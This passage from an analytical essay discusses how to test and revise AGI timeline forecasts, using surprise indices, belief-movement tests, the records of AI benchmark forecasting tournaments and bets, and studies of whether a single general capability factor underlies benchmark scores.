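Evidence that bears on one assumption by itself is better still. Gelman and Shalizi note that such evidence is often available and that it weakens Duhem's problem considerably. Epoch AI's measurements of algorithmic progress, for example, bore on a single assumption in Bio Anchors. The forecaster above could similarly check whether the method that reached the milestone also works on tasks it wasn't designed for.

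### Improbable events and surprising ones

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses, so a forecaster with only one model and no catch-all hypothesis can't use it to discover that the model is bad. Noticing that something very improbable has happened isn't enough either, because improbable things happen constantly. If you are dealt thirteen cards from a shuffled pack, the exact hand you get had a probability of less than one in six hundred billion, and this gives you no reason to suspect the dealer.

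The mathematician Warren Weaver addressed this in 1948 with a "surprise index", which Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, discusses. It compares the probability of what happened with the probability that outcomes have on average:

surprise index = (sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes) ÷ (probability of the actual outcome)

Every hand of cards is equally improbable, so the surprise index is 1 whichever hand you get, and no hand is surprising. If an event with a 2% chance happens and the only alternative had a 98% chance, the index is about 48.

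The index for a forecast depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose someone spreads the probability of a milestone evenly over the next fifty years, so that each year has a 2% chance, and the milestone arrives in the first year. The index is 1 if we list the outcomes year by year, but 48 if we list them as "in the first year" and "later", even though the forecast and the event are the same. To use the index fairly, people have to choose the division before they see the result. For timelines, the natural choice is usually "by this date or not".

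The statistician I. J. Good developed a related index, and later writers have used the idea to test a model when no rival model exists. In *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, Howard (2009) likens his measure to a p-value, Weaver's to an odds ratio and Good's to the logarithm of an odds ratio. Howard's test rejects a model if the observation is surprising compared with what else might have occurred.

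Arbital's *Strictly confused* draws a similar distinction with coins. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads seven times in a row, the fair-coin hypothesis looks bad only in comparison with a rival such as "always heads", because any other sequence of seven was just as improbable under that hypothesis. But if a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time produces a random-looking mixture of heads and tails, the hypothesis has predicted the flips less well than we would expect if it were true. We can therefore see that something is wrong before we have thought of a fair coin as the alternative.

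A forecaster's record can reveal the same kind of failure. Suppose she makes twenty predictions, each with 95% confidence, and six fail. She should have expected about one failure. If her confidence was justified and the predictions were independent, the chance of six or more failures was about one in three thousand. She should conclude that something is wrong with her method, even if she doesn't know what. If a single cause made all six fail, the record would be much weaker evidence against her method.

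### When to reject a model outright

Gelman and Shalizi think people should test models in this way much more often. Bayesian updating moves weight between the models on a list. If all of them are false, which they regard as normal in social science, the weight tends to settle on whichever comes closest to predicting the data. That model may still be badly wrong about the quantity people care about, and updating alone won't reveal the error.

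They recommend simulating data from the model and checking whether the results look like the real data. Their main example is a study of income and voting in the American states. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others, but assumed that income affected voting in the same way everywhere. When they plotted the model against the survey results, it clearly didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

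Forecasters could check a timeline model in much the same way if it also predicts spending, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. They would run the model many times from its starting year and see whether the real record since then looks like a typical run. If the record is unusual in only one respect, that mismatch also suggests which part of the model to examine for a fault.

Rejecting a model doesn't require a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies had made it clear that the theory had to change, though relativity and quantum mechanics didn't exist yet. But they check a model to learn how it fails, not to declare it false, since they already assume it is. They would usually rather expand the model than choose between it and a rival. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's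 "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

A failed check also doesn't give decision makers a probability to use. Physicists in 1900 could wait for a better theory, but a government deciding what to do about AGI needs some probability in the meantime. The catch-all calculation provides one, though its numbers are partly guesses. It makes sense to use the check to find out whether a model has a problem, and the calculation to decide how much probability to move away from it while looking for a better one.

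One miss rarely justifies giving a model no weight. In the catch-all example, an event with a 2% chance under the model cut the model's weight from 90% to 47%. Three independent misses of that size would take it below 1%, where ignoring the model does no harm. A single event could do the same if it were practically impossible under the model. If its probability were 0.01% instead of 2%, the model's weight would fall to about 0.4%.

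People can also reject a model for other reasons, such as that nothing connects its inputs to AGI. That was Yudkowsky's objection to Bio Anchors, and it would have been just as strong if every milestone had come on schedule. A failed forecast can prompt people to look for such a flaw. If they find one in the part of the model that produces the AGI date, and have no independent estimate to put in its place, they have good reason to discard the date, but a flaw elsewhere in the model doesn't give them that reason.

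### Beliefs that move too much

A forecaster who follows the news closely may face the opposite danger, of moving a long way after every release. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require anyone to know what the right beliefs were. It uses two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
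- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.

If someone updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting probability, the expected movement in their probability equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. People should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should on average leave them more certain. Someone who often makes large changes to their probability without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

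Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, and up to 50% again.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% → 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% → 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.04 |

Her movement totals 0.12 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.04, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.16. All of that excess comes from the two steps up to 50%. The test cannot detect an error in a step that starts at 50%, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are always equal for such a step.

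The excess proves very little, since the two quantities have to match only on average. A perfect Bayesian at 30% can have up to a 60% chance of moving to 50% next, if the only alternative is dropping to zero. From 50%, she can have up to a 71% chance of moving back to 30%, if the only alternative is certainty that AGI will come by 2040. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives up to a 26% chance that she would go from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, and then to 50% again.

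A starting probability of 30% implies an expected total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. That equals about 2,100 changes of one percentage point, 21 changes of ten points, or five of twenty. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound says that a Bayesian who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement of 4.2 or more. A tighter version lowers this threshold to about 2.5, which would still take more than sixty swings between 30% and 50%. They believe the true limits are lower, but three such swings are still far too few to show that someone isn't updating as a Bayesian would.

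Updating too little is even harder to detect in one person. A comment on the LessWrong post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no chance after that. In a typical week, her estimate should change by only about a tenth of a percentage point. She may go years without a noticeable change and then jump to 100% when the event happens. A forecaster whose estimate has hardly changed since 2020 may be stubborn, or she may have seen no evidence that favored one of her hypotheses over another.

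The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. Forecasters with this habit will revise their AGI forecasts too much after each surprise. But AGI is a single unresolved question, and one forecaster's revisions on it aren't enough to establish whether she is overreacting.

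The test also needs probabilities of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040 under an unchanged definition. Augenblick and Rabin prove that it fails for a series of expected values unless we also know how uncertain the person was, because if extreme enough outcomes are possible, any sequence of expected values could be quite likely. Most reports of real forecasts give median dates, which are no easier to judge. If someone puts 49% on AGI before 2035, 2% on the years from 2035 to 2060 and 49% on later dates or never, moving two percentage points from the last group to the first shifts her median from the middle of the 2035 to 2060 period to before 2035. A jump of more than a decade in a published median may therefore reflect either a large change in the forecaster's probabilities or a very small one.

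## How often forecasts of AI milestones have missed, and in which direction

A forecaster's revisions to a single unresolved question are weak evidence of her skill. Forecasts of AI milestones are more useful because many can now be checked, and several groups have collected them in advance since 2019. The results show how often people missed and whether they expected too much progress or too little. The argument for moving AGI dates earlier depends on the misses being mostly in one direction.

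### Steinhardt's forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a site that pays for accuracy, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. They gave probability distributions for the top score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

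| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell far out in the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. The other two results fell within the range they had considered possible. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters, and in 2021 the forecasters' prediction that a system would pass 50% on MATH by 2025 had struck him as surprisingly high.

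Google's Minerva model came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But the closing date only partly explains the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that systems would score above 50.3% even by then.

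In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and the MMLU score was slightly above his median (66th percentile). Both results were well within the range he expected.

In 2021 he had only commented on other people's forecasts, but in 2022 he wrote down full probability distributions and his reasoning, so he could later check both. For MATH, he listed ways researchers might improve the score, estimated how many points each could add, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. Most of the improvements he listed happened, at roughly the size he had guessed. But he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that the next record might go to a system with less mathematical training than Minerva. The system that set the record was trained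 on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

Steinhardt also had an easier task than the 2021 forecasters, since he already knew about Minerva, and he noted that two results are a small sample. But Hypermind's forecasters had the same information and another month, and they did worse, again missing MMLU by a wide margin. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt.

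*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because nobody had registered their forecasts in 2021 and Steinhardt's low opinion of them came from hallway conversations. He suspected that effort explained part of the difference, because people think harder about a number they have to submit than about one they mention in passing.

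### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the superforecasters' late AGI dates, also asked about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and some experts in the subjects of the questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

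| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but they didn't always give the actual outcome a low probability. The experts gave the QuALITY score a nearly 50% chance. The superforecasters did give low probabilities to the results on the Olympiad, MATH and MMLU.

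The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four outcomes happening was at most 2.3%, their figure for the Olympiad. It may not have been far below that, because better language models helped with all four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000.

Some of the superforecasters' first answers on MATH were hard to defend. In the opening stage, they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, around the time Minerva reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The opening figures may partly reflect people running out of time.

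The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected about $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a habit of expecting little change can't fully explain their errors about AI.

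Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

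The institute also tested whether people who had done well on the short-run questions held different views about the long run. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, so nobody can use the tournament's accuracy scores to pick out the people whose views on long-run risk deserve the most trust. But the long-run views were estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, not AGI dates, and the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The result therefore doesn't show whether people who forecast AI milestones well also have better AGI timelines.

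### What an early Olympiad gold was supposed to show

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems that require written proofs. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, forecast the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* how he would change his views if he lost.

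He said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Given his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies a 12.8% chance of gold in the first case and 6.4% in the second. It also implies that if no AI had won gold, he should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7%.

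He would also have raised his probability of a very abrupt transition to powerful AI from 30% to 50%. But he thought a gold would be weak evidence about his other disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment. Few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and his 8% came mainly from intuition about a field he had never worked in.

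Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so he would gain one bit of credit if it happened, meaning that an observer who had trusted them equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. A commenter said a doubling was far too large an update because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that a much smaller one would be reasonable. Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he named several developments that fitted Christiano's view better than his, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ends the world.

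In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Christiano accepted that he had lost. No system solved the hardest problem, which he had given a 4% chance, and he had said that a gold without the hardest problems would shift his estimate in the same direction but by less. By his own rule, his estimate should have ended up between 25% and 40%.

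Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues for an even smaller update. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, but in 2025 the five problems that the models solved rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, and the sixth rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability, though solving five problems with a single submission and no logical gaps showed that they had become more reliable.

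This is a good reason for someone who followed AI mathematics closely in the spring of 2025 not to be shocked in July, but a weaker one for someone who made a forecast in 2021. That person has to account for everything that happened in between, including the abilities that made the gold unsurprising by then. Forecasters should also have allowed for an easy set of problems from the start. Christiano had pointed out that with four contests to choose from, one would probably suit AI.

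How much the gold should change anyone's views also depends on when it came. A participant in the thread *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* wrote that a gold in 2023 would have led them to expect transformative AI well before 2030. A gold in the last year of Christiano's window is less striking. However, in July 2026 several AI systems earned perfect scores by solving all six problems, including the hardest.

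### Forecasts that were close, or too high

Other forecasting exercises have had more mixed results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasters have no bias, the answers should spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many in the lowest tenth as in the highest. Across all the questions, he found no evidence of an uneven spread.

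When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It had perhaps also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. The lack of overall bias therefore came partly from errors that cancelled out.

This could mean that AI progresses quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag. Prieto was wary of that reading. The computing questions, for instance, included one on the total power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of new papers over six months also depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark errors are probably more relevant to revising an AGI date than an overestimate of supercomputer capacity.

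The crowd was also not very accurate. About 70% of its forecasts beat a distribution that spread probability evenly over the allowed range, but its average score was well below the site's average for similar questions. Metaculus examined all of its AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Prieto found no strong sign that the crowd did worse on questions about two years away than on those under a year away. This is mild evidence that accuracy doesn't fall sharply as forecasts extend further ahead, but many AGI timelines cover twenty or thirty years, far longer than the periods he compared.

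The 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, produced the best benchmark forecasts of any of these exercises. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts, which people made around the start of the year, with the results at the end:

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
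| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

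OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024, while the survey was open. FrontierMath forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low at the median, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The later forecasters had reason to update on o3, but updated slightly too much.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Even so, 70% of the respondents who gave an 80% interval had the result inside it. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a respondent who tripled the correct figure would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times.

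These respondents were unusual. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The close benchmark forecasts therefore show that people who expected rapid progress were about right for 2025, not that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating it.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey group was about right on benchmarks. This accuracy doesn't favour the group's median date of 2030 over later dates, because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who work at the AI Futures Project and expect AGI early, both did well overall, but each made his worst forecast on RE-Bench, where he expected too much progress.

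### What has resolved since

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the institute asked participants to predict the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

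A reader's comment makes the experts' error look less dramatic. The set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five, and the experts' 2026 forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 had already reached the score the experts expected at the end of 2030, but it beat their 2026 forecast by only about three problems, which is a small basis for judging anyone's view of AI progress.

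*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon from a survey in April and May 2026. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was already too low, and the other two medians were less than half an hour above the new figure, with almost eight months of the year left.

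Another of the panel's surveys was about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the published summary left out much of the nuance in the forecasts. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. An estimated tie doesn't yet settle when AI will beat superforecasters.

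In January, Cotra published ten predictions for 2026, and in August she scored them with help from two AI models (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In each of five areas, she had named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had clearly managed two of the ten: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the Olympiad's hardest problem. She thought it had probably managed two more, a simple visual novel and, at least in spirit, a publishable mathematics paper, but it was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

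She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. The count alone doesn't establish this, because her probabilities add up to five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and AI had achieved between two and four. Most of the evidence is in mathematics, where she had given the harder task only a 20% chance.

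Early results from any group of year-end benchmark forecasts will contain too many underestimates, because the best score on a benchmark can only rise. A forecast for December can turn out too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. This applies to the panel's time horizon question and to Cotra's predictions. It will also apply to the AI Futures Project and AI Digest's 2026 survey if people score it early. That survey closed in January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Most of it can't be scored fairly before the end of the year.

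### Why forecasts missed, and what each cause implies

Errors in forecasts of AI benchmark results have tended to be underestimates of progress, especially in forecasts made in 2021 and 2022. How this should affect a predicted date for AGI depends on why the forecasters were wrong.

One cause was that developers spent more money and used more computation than forecasters expected. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Over ten years, spending would grow two- or threefold at the superforecasters' rates and 19- to 660-fold at Epoch AI's.

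Someone who made this mistake should rerun her model with the right growth rate, which moves her AGI forecast earlier if she thinks computation limits progress. But the extra growth can't continue indefinitely, because companies will run short of money or chips, so she should add more probability to the years before growth slows than to the years after. If AGI hasn't come by the time growth slows, her later dates may need little change.

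New techniques caused other misses. When people forecast scores on the MATH benchmark in 2021, researchers had tested only a few systems on it. None of the published results used chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, or took the most common of several answers. Minerva combined both with extra training on mathematics. Forecasters couldn't have known which technique would work, but they could have looked at how scores on new benchmarks usually change. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

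A miss of this kind is a reason to allow for more inventions, since the next one might also shorten the path to AGI. That mainly means giving more probability to early dates, though someone who thinks AGI may need a very different approach can still leave much of her probability on late ones. How much to add depends on how widely the technique applies. A method that improves reasoning in many subjects should move an AGI date more than one that works only on competition mathematics, which should hardly move it.

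Some forecasters didn't try hard enough. Hypermind's 2022 MMLU forecast was lower than the score that combining two already published methods would give, and a participant suspected that some people had never updated old entries. The remedy is to redo the forecast more carefully. We learn little about AI from this mistake, because people who had read the available papers could have avoided it. If the same person produced an AGI date just as quickly, we have a reason to trust that date less, but it could be too early as easily as too late.

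Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasters looked more certain than they were. Lifland, one of the forecasters, had complained about this in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that, with a better interface, the MMLU result would have fallen within his 90% interval, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The interface may therefore explain his miss on MMLU, but it doesn't explain the one on MATH. The part of an error that came from the interface is no reason to revise an AGI date, unless the forecaster entered that date through the same form.

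The rules of a question can have a similar effect. Steinhardt's MATH question didn't allow systems to use a calculator or run code, and the qualifying record was 69.6%. A few weeks after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Someone interested in what AI can do in practice might count the higher figure and conclude that Steinhardt had expected too little.

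All of these causes can contribute to the same miss, so forecasters can blame whichever one suits their timelines, such as the interface if they expect AGI late or underestimated computation if they expect it early. Writing down the expected sources of improvement, as Steinhardt does, makes this harder because anyone can compare the list with what researchers did.

### Which misses people hear about

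MATH is the best-known result of Steinhardt's contest. Progress on adversarial images in the same contest was slower than forecasters expected, but few people mention it. Progress that falls short of a forecast gets less attention because, unlike a system that beats one, it usually comes without an announcement.

Good forecasters can look biased if people hear more about high results than low ones. Suppose forecasters predict 100 scores and are perfectly calibrated. About five results will fall above their 95th percentile and about five below their 5th. If people hear about four of the high results and one of the low ones, they may conclude that forecasters keep underestimating AI.

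The remedy is to count every question in a set chosen in advance. Counted this way, forecasts of benchmark results were still too low. Results on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were higher than forecasters expected, as were those on the Metaculus tournament's benchmark questions taken together. But the full count also includes forecasts of computing power and public concern that were too high, which people rarely cite when they argue about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, which would show more clearly whether any group has a lasting bias.

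Even questions chosen in advance may not represent what AGI requires. As TsviBT argued, the tasks that are easiest to score are also the ones developers can most easily train AI on. Cotra gave this as a reason not to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones after smaller ones came early. Nearly every benchmark forecast here has the same problem, so even if forecasters consistently underestimate benchmark scores, that may be only a weak sign that they also underestimate progress on work that is harder to score, such as running a long project with other people.

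## Whether progress in one domain predicts progress in others

DeepMind built AlphaGo only to play Go, so its early win gave no direct evidence about other tasks, and people had to guess whether its methods would work elsewhere. The systems that surprise forecasters today can handle many kinds of tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed record results for the model in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, professional work and computer use.

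The main reason the Go precedent may not carry over is that unexpectedly fast progress in several domains at once makes a common cause more plausible, such as more computation or better general methods. A forecaster can attribute one early win to an easy problem, as Mowshowitz did with Go, but that explanation is harder to believe when a single model beats expectations in mathematics, programming and computer use at about the same time.

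### How much one number explains

Researchers look for a common factor by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. With twelve benchmarks, this sum would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

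An early study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), covered 591 models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covered far fewer, because only 19 models had scores on all five of his chosen benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) took scores from a public leaderboard that tests every model the same way, and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the most varied tests, including video questions, a factory-building game and office tasks on a computer.

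| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least eight scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as the usual share when psychologists analyse people's scores on cognitive tests. The shares in the table aren't strictly comparable with one another. Krakauer's five benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or programming in writing, so their agreement is unsurprising. Epoch AI used a wider range of benchmarks, which gave models more ways to differ, and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

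Epoch AI found a second, much weaker dimension that was only borderline significant. Models at one end of it were good at long tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest toward that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Zhu also tried to predict scores, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. For each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation among models left out of the fitting. Release date and size accounted for only 46%, so the other benchmarks provided a good deal of information that date and size did not.

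But the eleven benchmarks always included the other three work benchmarks, and the method needed some models' scores on the target to predict the rest. It can therefore help predict how the next model will do on a kind of office work that already has a test, but not how well AI does a job that nobody has tested.

### Why scores can rise together for separate reasons

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if neither ability affects the other, just as older schoolchildren have bigger feet and also know more words. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put those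 models in roughly the same order.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. In an analysis that divided the shared variation among three factors, the largest factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. There were so few models that the 95% interval for this change runs from a five-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes too much for measuring general ability, since later models are better partly because developers have found better general methods.

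Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, one dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. This could mean that models have started to specialise, but the later group is small. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

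Even a correlation that had nothing to do with dates would have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look about the same under either. In the deep explanation, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets better results on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

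The difference matters a lot to someone revising an AGI date. If the deep explanation is right, an early success in mathematics is evidence about AI progress in law, management and tasks nobody has thought to test. If the contingent one is right, the success is mainly evidence of how much developers can achieve where they have money, training data and a way to score the answers. A forecaster could still infer something about other domains with those three things, since the same companies and chips serve all of them, but little about work where training data is scarce or where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

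Epoch AI took the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming with tools and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though developers could be spending that money even if the training also helped in other domains. Early language models are evidence against the contingent explanation. Developers trained them only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet the models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

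### What the tests leave out

A study of benchmark scores can include only abilities that have benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac noted that none of their twelve tests measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence tests, and that this may have made the general factor look stronger than it is. Some researchers found one factor and others three, which *ADELE technical blog* attributes partly to the same problem. The number of factors can't be trusted until the tests cover most of the relevant abilities.

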